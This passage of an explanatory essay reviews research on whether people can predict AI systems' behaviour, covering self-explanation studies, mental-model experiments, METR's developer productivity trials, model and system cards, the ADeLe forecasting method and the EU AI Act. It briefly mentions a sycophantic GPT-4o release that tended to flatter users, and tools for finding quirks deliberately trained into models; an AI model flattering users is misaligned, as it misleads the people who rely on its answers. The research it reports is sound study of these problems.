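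Earlier studies found such tools useful for detecting quirks that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues think that was an easier problem, because a planted quirk often shows up as something out of place in the conversation, such as a secret word. Natural mistakes usually depend on something already in the prompt. The experiment also excluded any tool that changes the network, because using one would come close to running the test itself. Gao's team did predict a new failure from the circuit for closing brackets, but they had traced how the parts of the network were connected, which a list of what is active does not show.

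Training a model on the results of these investigations was more successful. Two models became much better at predicting whether a change to the prompt would alter their own behaviour, including in hint tests they had not trained on. They were then about as accurate as Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. But a model trained on another model's behaviour predicted that behaviour just as well as the other model did, so this experiment showed no sign of the self-knowledge that Mayne's team reported. The two tests are quite different, and the effect Mayne's team found was small enough that this experiment could easily have missed it.

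Models trained to write full explanations did less well. Their explanations helped weak AI predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations confidently named specific changes that often had no effect.

### When people make the predictions

The studies by Mayne's and Karvonen's teams used AI models as predictors because they are cheap and can make thousands of predictions. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also asked people. Their 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and the answer from a "robot" (in fact GPT-4), then predicted its answer to a follow-up question. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation. The study drew 100 follow-up questions from each of seven sources.

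| How the follow-up question was made | Right without explanation | Right with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced | 76% | 80% |
| Assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
| "Some", "most" or "all" changed | 82% | 84% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| All questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

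Overall, the explanations raised people's prediction accuracy by 2 percentage points out of a possible 38.6, a gain of about 5% by Mayne's measure. That is about 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance, and Hong and Roth acknowledge that their sample was too small to measure small effects well.

Judging by the volunteers' notes, explanations helped when they stated a rule that applied directly to the new question. For example, one explanation mentioned programmes that give free school lunches to eligible children, and from this a volunteer correctly predicted the robot's answer to a question about how many children are guaranteed lunch. Explanations helped little when the new question changed a condition they had not mentioned. Some misled volunteers with a vivid but irrelevant detail. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous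 jobs, one volunteer gave up a correct prediction about police officers.

AI judges in the same study gained far more from the explanations, about 15 percentage points for a strong judge and 30 for a weak one. A judge could decline to answer if it considered the information insufficient, so part of its gain may have come from attempting more questions. On the questions that people also answered, the AI judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Chen's team had found that GPT-4 agreed with people almost as much as they agreed with one another, but on the narrower task of deciding what an explanation implies. The gains that Mayne's team measured are good evidence that self-explanations contain useful information, but they may greatly overstate how much of it people can use.

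The explanations raised the volunteers' confidence much more than their accuracy. Average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while accuracy rose by two percentage points. People who feel much surer of what a system will do have less reason to check its answers, even though their predictions are still wrong more than a third of the time.

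## Whether experience corrects people's expectations

Hong and Roth's volunteers knew GPT-4 only from a few dozen questions. Someone who uses a system every day sees hundreds of its outputs, but even that much experience may not correct their wrong ideas about it. Experience does gradually correct wrong ideas about simple machines. People who learned Kieras and Bovair's control panel without a diagram caught up by trial and error, because every button press had a visible result and the panel always behaved the same way. Trained systems often give their users neither visible results nor consistent behavior.

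### Six weeks outside the manager's door

Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007), in *How it Works*, followed eight workers in a university's human resources department for six weeks. A screen outside each of four managers' offices showed a colour between green and red, based on a trained system's estimate of how willing the manager was to be interrupted. For three months beforehand, the managers had reported hourly whether they were interruptible, and the system had been trained to predict their answers from signals from their computers, such as typing, open windows and the sound of talking. In tests, the system's estimates matched the managers' reports 94% to 98% of the time.

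None of the workers knew anything about programming. In interviews roughly a week apart, they explained what they thought the system could sense and how it arrived at a colour. Many initially believed, wrongly, that it read the manager's calendar. Over the six weeks, the workers dropped wrong guesses, so their lists of signals became shorter and a larger share of each list was right. But they learned nothing new about what the system did use, and the average number of correct signals was 2.1 in the first week and 2.0 in the last.

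Some of the workers' reasons for dropping a guess were poor. One worker ruled out cameras as "too Big Brother" and happened to be right. Another ruled out sound because the colour hadn't changed after she talked with her manager in the office, which was a sensible conclusion but wrong.

The workers' ideas about how the system combined the signals were much more stable. Two thought it followed a list of yes-or-no rules, and two thought it recognised the manager's current activity and looked up how important it was. Three thought it compared current activity with past averages, which was closest to the truth. The eighth doubted that a computer could judge this and believed that the manager set the colour by hand. When the interviewer asked why the screen might be red while the manager was free, this worker suggested that the manager had finished her work but not yet pressed the key. The worker's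 screen also listed the signals that had counted most, which the worker took to be the manager's own reasons for not wanting visitors.

The study was tiny, and the workers had less experience of the system than six weeks suggests. They and their colleagues filled in only 43 short surveys at the screens, 29 of them in the first two weeks, and reported relying on the colour in just nine. Tullio and colleagues studied how-it-works models rather than what-it-will-do models, so the worker who believed in a hidden remote control may have predicted the colour as well as anyone.

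In the first experiment described in Springer's *User Perceptions of Intelligent Systems*, people wrote about emotional experiences from the past week while an "E-meter" appeared to judge whether the mood of their writing was positive or negative. The meter actually moved at random. Many users could not tell, and some seemed to think it judged their emotions better than they did. Springer gives no figures, so it is hard to know how common either reaction was.

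Repeated use could expose such a meter. If it showed "positive" or "negative" at random, its readings would match the judgments of half its users on one piece of writing, but of only about 3% on five pieces in a row. Users would have to decide how each piece should score before they looked at the meter, though, because someone who looks first can usually find a gloomy sentence to justify a low reading.

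### Learning where a system fails

People learn much better when every mistake is visible and costs them money. In *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues built a game in which objects of different shapes, sizes and colours passed along an assembly line. An AI system called Marvin recommended whether to mark each object as defective. A player who accepted the recommendation gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. A player who pressed "compute" instead got the correct answer but earned nothing. Players could not tell on their own whether an object was defective, so they could earn money only by learning which kinds of object Marvin got wrong.

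Accepting a wrong recommendation from Marvin loses four times what accepting a right one earns, so by the threshold from Vafa's study, accepting is worthwhile only if Marvin is more than 80% likely to be right.

In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One player lost money on a small red circle and learned to override Marvin on those, but kept accepting its advice on small blue circles. After several losses the player learned to override those too, then made another mistake on a red one. The player took about 45 rounds to work out that colour was irrelevant, even though the rule depended on just size and shape and every choice got immediate feedback. The player made hardly any mistakes afterwards.

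Players earned less when the error boundary was more complicated, for example when Marvin was wrong about red squares and also about small circles. They also found the boundary harder to learn when Marvin's mistakes were less consistent. If Marvin was wrong about 85% of small circles, say, and never about anything else, players still improved over time. If it was also wrong about 15% of the other objects, they barely improved, and only about half made the best choice even in late rounds. Players also earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible patterns to consider.

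The failure in the least consistent version may be partly due to the payments. Outside the pattern, Marvin was right 85% of the time, so accepting its advice earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when it was never wrong there. A player who understood Marvin perfectly might reasonably have decided that one cent wasn't worth the risk of losing sixteen. On the other hand, the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove people who weren't trying. This probably also removed some who tried and failed to learn, so the results may overstate how well people learn.

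### When an update moves the errors

A player who has learned a system's error boundary can lose the benefit when developers improve the system. Bansal and colleagues summarise their companion study of updates, in which a more accurate version could make people and the system perform worse together because it made mistakes where people had learned to trust the old version.

The payments in the Marvin game show how this can happen. Suppose the old Marvin is wrong about the 20 small circles in every 100 objects. An update fixes all those errors but makes Marvin wrong about 10 large red squares. A player who doesn't know about the change keeps overriding Marvin on small circles and accepting everything else.

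| Version of Marvin | Player's belief | Accepted, right | Accepted, wrong | Earnings per 100 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, 80% accurate | Correct | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| New, 90% accurate | Out of date | 70 | 10 | $1.20 |
| New, 90% accurate | Correct | 90 | 0 | $3.60 |

Marvin makes half as many mistakes as before, but the player loses $2.00 per 100 objects until they notice the change. After that, they earn only 40 cents more per 100 objects than with the old version, so to break even they have to play five times as many rounds with the right belief as they played with the outdated one.

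Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers check how many inputs an updated system still gets right out of those it got right before, which is 70 out of 80 in the example. Developers can also train the updated system to avoid new mistakes, even if that makes it slightly less accurate overall. This would protect users who have learned the old boundary, but it wouldn't help new users, who would be better off with the more accurate system.

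### First impressions

People who see the same successes and failures can reach different conclusions depending on which came first. In *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2022) asked 110 students to check whether a kitchen's staff followed a list of rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. The students could search 30 cooking videos with an AI tool that recognised some things well, such as carrots, and others badly, such as pineapples. About half the students started with four rules that suited the tool and the rest with four that exposed its weaknesses, but everyone had worked through the same rules by the end.

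Students who saw the tool succeed first made more mistakes about the rules, apparently because they relied on it too much. Those who saw it fail first made fewer mistakes but underestimated how well it recognised the things it was good at. An ideal learner would have ended with the same beliefs in either order. The effects were modest (order accounted for about 6% of the variation in each measure), and nobody tested how long they lasted.

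The students also predicted whether the tool would match particular images to a search. After about 20 minutes of use, they were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Explanations of the tool's results made them more confident but no more accurate.

Nourani and colleagues point out that some of the tool's failures were harder to notice than others. The tool sorted videos into matches and non-matches, and the list of matches was usually shorter. Students could quickly check that list and spot a wrong match, but to find a match the tool had missed, they had to search the longer list. They were therefore more likely to learn about wrong matches than missed ones, however long they used the tool.

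### What a chatbot's users get to see

Chatbots give their users much poorer feedback than Marvin did, partly because the same question can get different answers. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the chatbot usually picks one partly at random (sampling). Suppose a chatbot answers a certain question correctly 70% of the time. If two people each ask it once, there is a 42% chance (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) that one gets a right answer and the other a wrong one, leaving them with opposite impressions of the system. Small changes in wording can have a similar effect, as Zhou's team found with simple additions.

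A worse problem is that wrong answers are often as fluent as right ones, so users overlook them. Suppose a chatbot gets 20 of every 100 answers wrong, but a user notices only the five most obvious mistakes. The user will think it is 95% accurate. After 1,000 answers, they will have noticed 50 mistakes and their estimate will still be 95%, but they will be much surer of it because it is based on ten times as many answers. More experience can correct this belief only if the user starts checking answers that look right.

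Steyvers and colleagues measured this overconfidence in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025). They calculated a model's confidence in an answer from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers, then compared it with people's confidence in that answer after reading the model's explanation. People overestimated how often the models were right, and their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' probabilities did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

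The gaps narrowed when the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's confidence, for instance to express doubt when its probabilities were low. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about the model's likely mistakes, but its ordinary answers left this out, so even someone who had read thousands of those answers would have missed most of it.

People may also fail to act on the mistakes they notice. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people with little knowledge of AI writing assistants to write a cover letter with one. The researchers put spelling and grammar mistakes into some of its suggestions. Half the participants had watched a video about how to use the assistant, and the other half a longer one that also explained how it produced suggestions.

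The group that knew more about the mechanism left more errors in their letters and accepted more faulty suggestions per word. Rismani and colleagues had expected the opposite, partly because in an eight-person pilot that group accepted proportionally half as many faulty suggestions. They suspect that understanding the assistant made people trust it too much. The analysis of faulty suggestions was exploratory, and the groups did not differ in how often they requested or edited suggestions, or in the relevance, flow and tone of their letters. Videos, rather than long use, had shaped these mental models. But participants in both groups said they had noticed mistakes in the suggestions, and some of the mistakes still ended up in letters to employers.

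An accurate observation can still lead people to a wrong explanation of how a system works. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (Fabes, Martin and colleagues, 2026) discusses chatbots that companies design as friends or partners. Users correctly notice that such a chatbot adapts to them, but many wrongly conclude that the relationship has changed it, as it would change a person. The model's weights stay the same throughout the conversation. For each reply, the model processes the available text again, which may include earlier messages and notes about the user that other software has stored.

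The two accounts predict the same behaviour while the stored notes exist, so a user can talk to the chatbot for months without finding out which is right. Deleting the notes reveals the difference, because the chatbot then loses what it appeared to have learned about its companion. Fabes and colleagues make a conceptual argument and do not measure how many users make this mistake.

### Developers who felt faster

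Programmers should be in a good position to learn what AI can do for them, because they use it constantly and can test its code. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers who maintained large open-source projects. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the leading models of early 2025.

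Before the trial, the developers predicted that AI would shorten their tasks by 24%. Afterward, they estimated that it had shortened them by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

| Source of the estimate | Time with AI for a task that takes 100 minutes without it |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the trial | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 minutes |
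| METR's measurement | 119 minutes |

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Willison, 2025) quotes METR's summary, which calls the slowdown surprising. Outside experts were even further off than the developers, with economists predicting a 39% time saving and machine-learning researchers 38%. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving the developers thought they had experienced.

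Their mistake is understandable, because each developer had little evidence about whether AI was helping. She did each task only once, with AI or without it, so she never saw how long it would have taken the other way. She also completed only about 15 tasks, and software tasks vary widely in length. Suppose task times typically vary by a factor of two in either direction. If she did eight tasks with AI and eight without, her typical times for the two groups would differ by a factor of 1.4 or more about a third of the time, even if AI made no difference. She could have timed every task and still not known whether AI was helping. METR could detect the slowdown only by combining results from many developers.

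The developers must therefore have judged their speed by something other than elapsed time. According to METR's analysis of screen recordings, when they used AI they spent less time writing code and searching for information, and more time writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the results. That may well have felt easier, and people can mistake easier work for faster work.

METR (2026) reported in February on a larger experiment that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the original trial, tasks now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). The estimate for newly recruited developers was 4% less time (15% less to 9% more), and both intervals include no effect.

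METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Others ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

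These developers may be right that AI now saves them a lot of time, but by refusing to work without it, they give up the only comparison that could show whether they are. METR notes that some developers report very high speedups, and the original trial is a good reason not to take such reports at face value.

### Beliefs that go out of date

Anyone who concluded from the 2025 trial that AI slows experienced programmers down may now be wrong too, because the tools have changed. METR also tracks models' "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at just over three and a half hours (214 minutes). METR puts that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours.

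Suppose a developer tested GPT-5 carefully and found that it usually failed at jobs that would take her a full working day. Six months later, the same belief about Opus 4.6 would have been wrong on the kinds of task METR uses, even though her reasoning and evidence were sound.

The time horizon is an average over a set of mostly software tasks, and METR's estimates become less reliable as they approach the longest tasks in the set. The average also doesn't show which tasks a new model has learned to do. A model with a longer horizon may still fail at a short task that its predecessor did well, as the updated Marvin did. A user who reads about the improvement and trusts the new model more in general could therefore be worse off than one who ignores the news.

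A chatbot may change before a user has finished testing it carefully. To have reasonable evidence that it is right at least 95% of the time on one kind of task, a user has to check 59 answers in a row and find no mistakes. A chatbot that was exactly 95% accurate would get 59 in a row right only about 5% of the time. Someone who checks one answer every working day needs nearly 12 weeks, and has to start again whenever the model changes. They may not know that it has changed, because developers often update a model without renaming it. For example, OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o under the same name as the version before it.

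### What heavy users do learn

Evidence that practice helps is mixed. Most of Marvin's players learned a simple error boundary within an hour, but many of Dreyfuss and Raux's participants still gave the AI system the wrong problems after practising with feedback. METR's first trial found no clear sign that developers with more experience of Cursor did better with it, up to about 50 hours of use. The one developer with more than 50 hours did work faster with AI, but this is a single person's result, and it concerns skill in using the tool, not the accuracy of the developer's beliefs about it.

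The strongest evidence that heavy users become accurate concerns how chatbots write. In *People Who Frequently Use ChatGPT for Writing Tasks Are Accurate and Robust Detectors of AI-Generated Text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people to judge whether articles were written by a human or an AI system. People who rarely used language models did little better than guessing. Five frequent users with no training for the task, deciding by majority vote, misclassified only one of 300 articles and outperformed most automatic detectors. They had noticed words that chatbots use often, as well as subtler patterns such as a uniform structure and tidy conclusions. Participants were not randomly assigned to use chatbots heavily, so people who were already good at judging prose may have been more likely to use them for writing.

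People can plausibly learn to recognise a chatbot's style from ordinary use, because the style varies little between subjects and every answer is another example of it. Its mistakes depend on the subject and the wording of the question, and users see them only when they check an answer. Someone can therefore read a chatbot's answers every day for a year and easily recognise its prose, but still have little idea how often it is wrong.

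## Whether documentation could do better than experience

Documentation can tell people things that would take them months to learn from experience, or that they would never learn because they don't notice the system's mistakes. For example, a chatbot's developer could tell users how often its answers are wrong. For this to work, people have to read the documentation and somebody has to know enough to write it.

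### The paradox of the active user

In 1987 John Carroll and Mary Beth Rosson described the "paradox of the active user". People would often save time overall by learning how their software works, but they seldom stop to learn it. One reason is motivation. Someone who opens a word processor wants to write a letter, and reading about the word processor delays the letter. The other reason is prior knowledge, because people interpret a new tool through those they already know. A typist who treats a word processor as a typewriter will be right about most of the keys but may press return at the end of every line.

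Impatience of this kind is often reasonable. Kieras and Bovair's participants spent longer learning how the control panel worked than they saved on the procedures that day. Nobody can tell before opening a manual how much time it will save, so a person who sensibly skips it each time can end up using a tool badly for years.

Sanchez and colleagues describe a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read files listed in .gitignore. The programmer has probably relied on prior knowledge in the same way, expecting the agent to leave those files out because Git, the version-control program, does. But the list is an instruction to Git, and another program on the same computer can open the files unless something else prevents it. Programmers often use the list to avoid sharing files that contain passwords.

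People who use a chatbot usually compare it with a person, not with an older machine. The human projection that Dreyfuss and Raux measured fits Carroll and Rosson's account well.

### How many people read manuals

Studies of ordinary software and household products mostly support the stereotype that people ignore the manual. Novick and Ward (2006), in *Why don't people read the manual?*, interviewed 25 computer users and found that they avoided both printed manuals and online help. Few had a printed manual for the programs they used most, and none complained about this. They had trouble finding the right search terms, and the explanations they found often disappointed them. Blackler, Gomez and colleagues (2016), in *Life is too short to RTFM*, gave questionnaires to 170 people over seven years and followed another 15 through diaries and interviews. Most people did not read their products'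 manuals, and younger people and more educated people were less likely to do so.

van Loggem (2014), in *'Nobody reads the documentation'*, disputes the stereotype. In the earlier surveys she collected, between 57% and 99% of people said they had consulted some kind of documentation. She also gave 69 students and 30 professionals a budget of tokens to spend on sources of information about software. The students spent 26% of their tokens on documentation and the professionals 40%. Both groups spent most on searching online and asking somebody.

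These results conflict less than they seem to, because someone who has consulted a manual at some point may not consult one whenever a problem comes up. In *Toward a more accurate view of when and how people seek help*, Novick and Elizalde (2007) report that 11 people observed at work ran into a software problem about once every 75 minutes. That is about six problems in an eight-hour day, or 1,500 in a working year of 240 days. Someone who opened the manual for one of them and asked a colleague about the rest would still count as a reader in van Loggem's surveys. The observations also suggested that interviews are a less reliable way to learn what people do, and van Loggem's participants were only imagining what they would do. The low figures are therefore probably closer to everyday behaviour, though nearly all of these studies are small.

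Avoiding the manual may be a good strategy for ordinary software. *The Micro-structure of Use of Help* analysed video of 14 people using Microsoft Publisher, a page-layout program, and found that they succeeded more often by trial and error than by consulting the help. *The role of help resources in users' solution patterns* (Elizalde, 2008) adds that most users find documentation harder to use than starting again or asking a colleague. Trial and error works in a page-layout program because a wrong guess usually produces a visibly wrong page. People who use the same strategy with a chatbot lose that feedback, because its wrong answers often look right.

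There is much less evidence on who reads documentation for AI systems. Model cards are the standard documents that accompany AI models, and according to *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025), the people who use them are often developers. Someone using a chatbot may not know these documents exist.

### One sentence at the right time

The sentence "The agent can read files listed in .gitignore" would correct the programmer's mistake. The developers can check whether this is true of their product because the part of an agent that opens files is ordinary software that people wrote, just as people designed Norman's calculators.

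The sentence would probably do little good in a manual. People look for help when they have a question, and this programmer doesn't have one because she thinks she already knows the answer. Novick and Elizalde similarly found that people spent about a minute looking for a solution when they noticed a problem, but lost much more time when they used a slow method without knowing a direct one existed. Better search terms and clearer explanations do not help someone who has no reason to search.

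The agent could instead display the sentence and ask for permission the first time it is about to open one of the listed files. Google's *People + AI Guidebook*, for designers of AI products, recommends this kind of timing because people learn better when short, explicit information appears just when they need it. It warns that people sometimes skip introductory screens because they are eager to start, and suggests letting them try a low-risk action right away, such as applying a photo filter they can undo with a tap. The warning about the unusual apartment in Poursabzi-Sangdeh's experiments helped in a similar way.

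Google offers a template for what to tell people when they first use a product. The designer fills in what the product is, how it will help and what it is "not able to" do right now, then tells users that it will become more relevant over time and explains how they can improve it. One of Google's examples shows why the limits need stating. People who hear that an app tags photos automatically assume it recognises a friend as they would, but it may miss photos that show her from behind.

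That advice suits a photo app with a few main limitations. A chatbot has far more, and a designer would struggle to choose which to put in the blank. The promise of steady improvement could also mislead users, since an update can bring new mistakes. Google presents the template as design guidance and does not report testing whether it helps readers predict a product's behaviour.

Rismani's participants left more errors in their letters after learning how the writing assistant worked, which makes Google's advice to explain benefits and leave out the technology easier to defend. Developers can also ask users which facts they need. Michelle Brachman and colleagues did this in *Building Appropriate Mental Models* (2025), a study of what users know and want to know about a chatbot that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

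### What model cards leave out

Describing what a model learned is harder than describing which files a program can open. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card for this purpose. *Knowledge Cards* (2026) explains that they wanted developers to state a model's intended use, known limitations and performance for different groups of people. A hospital could then learn from the card, rather than from its own patients, that a classifier of skin disease works less well on dark skin, for instance.

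*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined what developers had written about their models. It covered all 74,970 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, as of October 2022. Only 32,111 of them, or 43%, had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to identify which of the standard sections each card contained.

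| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The Limitations and Evaluation sections are the most useful to someone who wants to predict a model's mistakes, but most cards had neither. Only 17.4% of cards had a Limitations section, and 27.2% of those sections discussed limitations of the model itself, which is about 5% of all cards. The other Limitations sections covered gaps in the training data or were disclaimers such as "not intended for production". Evaluation sections tended to give a single score for a whole test, which can hide poor results for a particular group.

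A developer can describe a model's training from memory, but she has to search for its failures, and what she finds may put users off. The audit of model cards predates ChatGPT, and many of the nearly 75,000 models in the collection were hardly used. Still, the cards for most of the hundred most popular models also had no section on limitations, and the share of cards with one was falling.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards increase a model's downloads. One of them spent about 40 minutes per model writing detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. In one batch of 16, average weekly downloads rose by 29% over the next three weeks, with no clear change among similar models that did not get new cards. In the other batch of 26, downloads rose by about 2%, as they did for the comparison models. The researchers suspect that the Thanksgiving holiday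 may have hidden an effect in that batch. Even a clear rise would show only that a card attracts people to a model. The experiment did not test whether reading a card helps people predict what the model will do.

### What a system card covers

Companies that release the leading models publish system cards, which are longer than most model cards and report tests, risks and known limits. Much of their content concerns rare but serious dangers. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, Anthropic judged that the models had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. That judgement matters a great deal to governments, but it does not help someone who wants Fable 5 to count the patches of grass in an aerial photograph, a kind of task the model did very badly at in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

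Puhlfürß compared 10 published model cards with 26 sets of guidelines on ethics and AI. Developers wrote mostly about what their models could do and how reliable they were, and neglected explainability and users' autonomy. But a statement about reliability may still be too general to use. *Knowledge Cards* points out that a model card may describe in prose the limitations of a system as a whole, but does not explain how the system reasons about a particular concept. Someone who reads that a chatbot "may make mistakes" still can't tell whether to trust its answer about a drug dose.

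Despite the name, system cards also tend to leave out much of the system. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) argues that most of them concentrate on the underlying model and omit the other software in the product, including the controls on what the product may access, how long it keeps data and what it records. The programmer's sentence about .gitignore is about one of these omitted parts. A card could describe the coding agent's model perfectly without covering which files the agent opens.

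*Blueprints of Trust* also calls for "living" cards that record updates and fixed problems. These would help users whose beliefs about a model are out of date, if developers also listed the tasks on which the new version is worse. Most cards are web pages or PDFs that other software cannot easily use. If they had a standard format, a coding agent could check the relevant entry and display a warning, so the programmer would not have to read the card.

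### A score describes a whole setup

The software through which a model is run, called a harness, can also change how capable the model is. It determines, for example, how much of its earlier work the model receives at each step. On the same day in September 2026, ARC Prize reported two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike, and 99.9% with a harness that used features OpenAI designed for managing the model's earlier work.

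Both scores are correct, but the first is better for comparing GPT-6 Astra with its rivals, while the second shows what the model can do with software built to suit it. A customer may use the model through a third setup that nobody has tested on the puzzles. If a company's documentation gives only one of the scores, readers will attribute it to the model alone and may expect too much or too little from the product. A card that reports a score therefore needs to describe the harness too.

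### From an average to a forecast

Even a score from exactly the right setup is only an average. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems. The score does not distinguish between an easy problem in the set and a hard one, so it gives a user no way to tell which of the two the model will get right. Lexin Zhou, who also led the 2024 study of models' errors on easy questions, worked with colleagues on a way to forecast success on individual questions. Their method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), works as follows:

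1. The researchers wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science or understanding what other people believe. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with examples at every level.
2. A language model used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks.
3. The researchers gave the questions to each model they wanted to study. On each scale, they defined its ability as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. The 18 abilities make up its profile.
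4. They trained a separate predictor on the ratings and the model's results. Given the ratings of a new question, it estimates the chance that the model will answer correctly. It also takes into account how easy the question is to guess.

In the researchers' example with four scales, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is 2 and the question demands 4. A person can also use the profile to understand why the model fails, without looking at its weights.

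They tested the predictors on 15 models, up to OpenAI's o1, and measured the predictors' accuracy by AUC, where random guessing gives 0.5. The last column of the table shows how much such accuracy could help a user, assuming that a chatbot would get 20 of 100 questions wrong, that the user asks only the 80 it is predicted to be most likely to get right, and that the predictor's ratings follow bell curves.

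| Questions the predictor had to judge | AUC | Wrong answers among the 80 |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 9 |
| Tasks left out of its training | 0.81 | 10 |
| Whole collections of tasks left out | 0.75 | 11 |
| Any questions, using only the model's average score | 0.50 | 16 |

The forecasts would remove a good share of the mistakes, but at least 9 of the 80 answers would still be wrong, which is too many for someone who needs 95% accuracy across all 80 questions. That person would have to ask only questions with very high predicted chances of success, and the number of those would depend on the model and the work. On average, the predicted chances were within about 1 percentage point of the real success rates on familiar tasks and within 4 points on the most unfamiliar ones.

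These results count against the idea that a trained system's errors are too irregular for anyone to predict from outside. Eighteen ratings with ordinary names, plus one for guessing, predicted success on familiar tasks about as well as a language model fitted to the full text of the questions, and did better on unfamiliar tasks. The predictor that uses these ratings is harder to read, because it is one of Breiman's random forests. On whole collections of tasks that the predictors had not seen, the predictions lost the most accuracy for reasoning models, the type closest to those people use now. The researchers attribute the drop largely to gaps in the battery of questions, which has too few very hard questions and little on tasks in which a model must act over many steps, as a coding agent does.

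The experiment tested whether a computer could forecast a model's success from the ratings, but not whether a person who saw the profile could do the same. The evidence on other explanations suggests that people might gain much less. A developer could avoid that problem by building the predictor into the product and showing a warning beside answers that are likely to be wrong. The predictor would need new results for every version of the model, but a developer can run thousands of test questions far more easily than a user can check 59 answers.

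Users also want to know a system's propensities, meaning what it tends to do as distinct from what it can do. In April 2025, GPT-4o was able to disagree with its users but tended to flatter them, and no profile of its abilities would have revealed this. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the ADeLe questions in work on measuring propensities.

### What European law will require

Under Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, companies that supply high-risk AI systems will have to provide instructions for use. High-risk systems include many of those used to select job applicants or decide who gets credit. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy it reached in testing and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also report its performance for particular groups of people. Suppliers must explain how to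 interpret the output and how people should oversee the system, and describe any planned changes to it.

These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the National Law Review, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws.

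Article 13 would fill several of the gaps that Liang and colleagues found, since a supplier could no longer describe the training at length and leave out the limitations. But suppliers can disclose only the limitations they know about. The developers of the horse classifier could not have warned anyone about source tags before other researchers discovered that it relied on them. The duty to foresee problems may push suppliers to test more widely, but they cannot test every input.

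The instructions are for the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank, not for the person applying for a loan. This makes some sense, because a bank can pay somebody to study them. But general-purpose chatbots do not count as high-risk just because millions of people use them, so Article 13 alone will not give most chatbot users any instructions.
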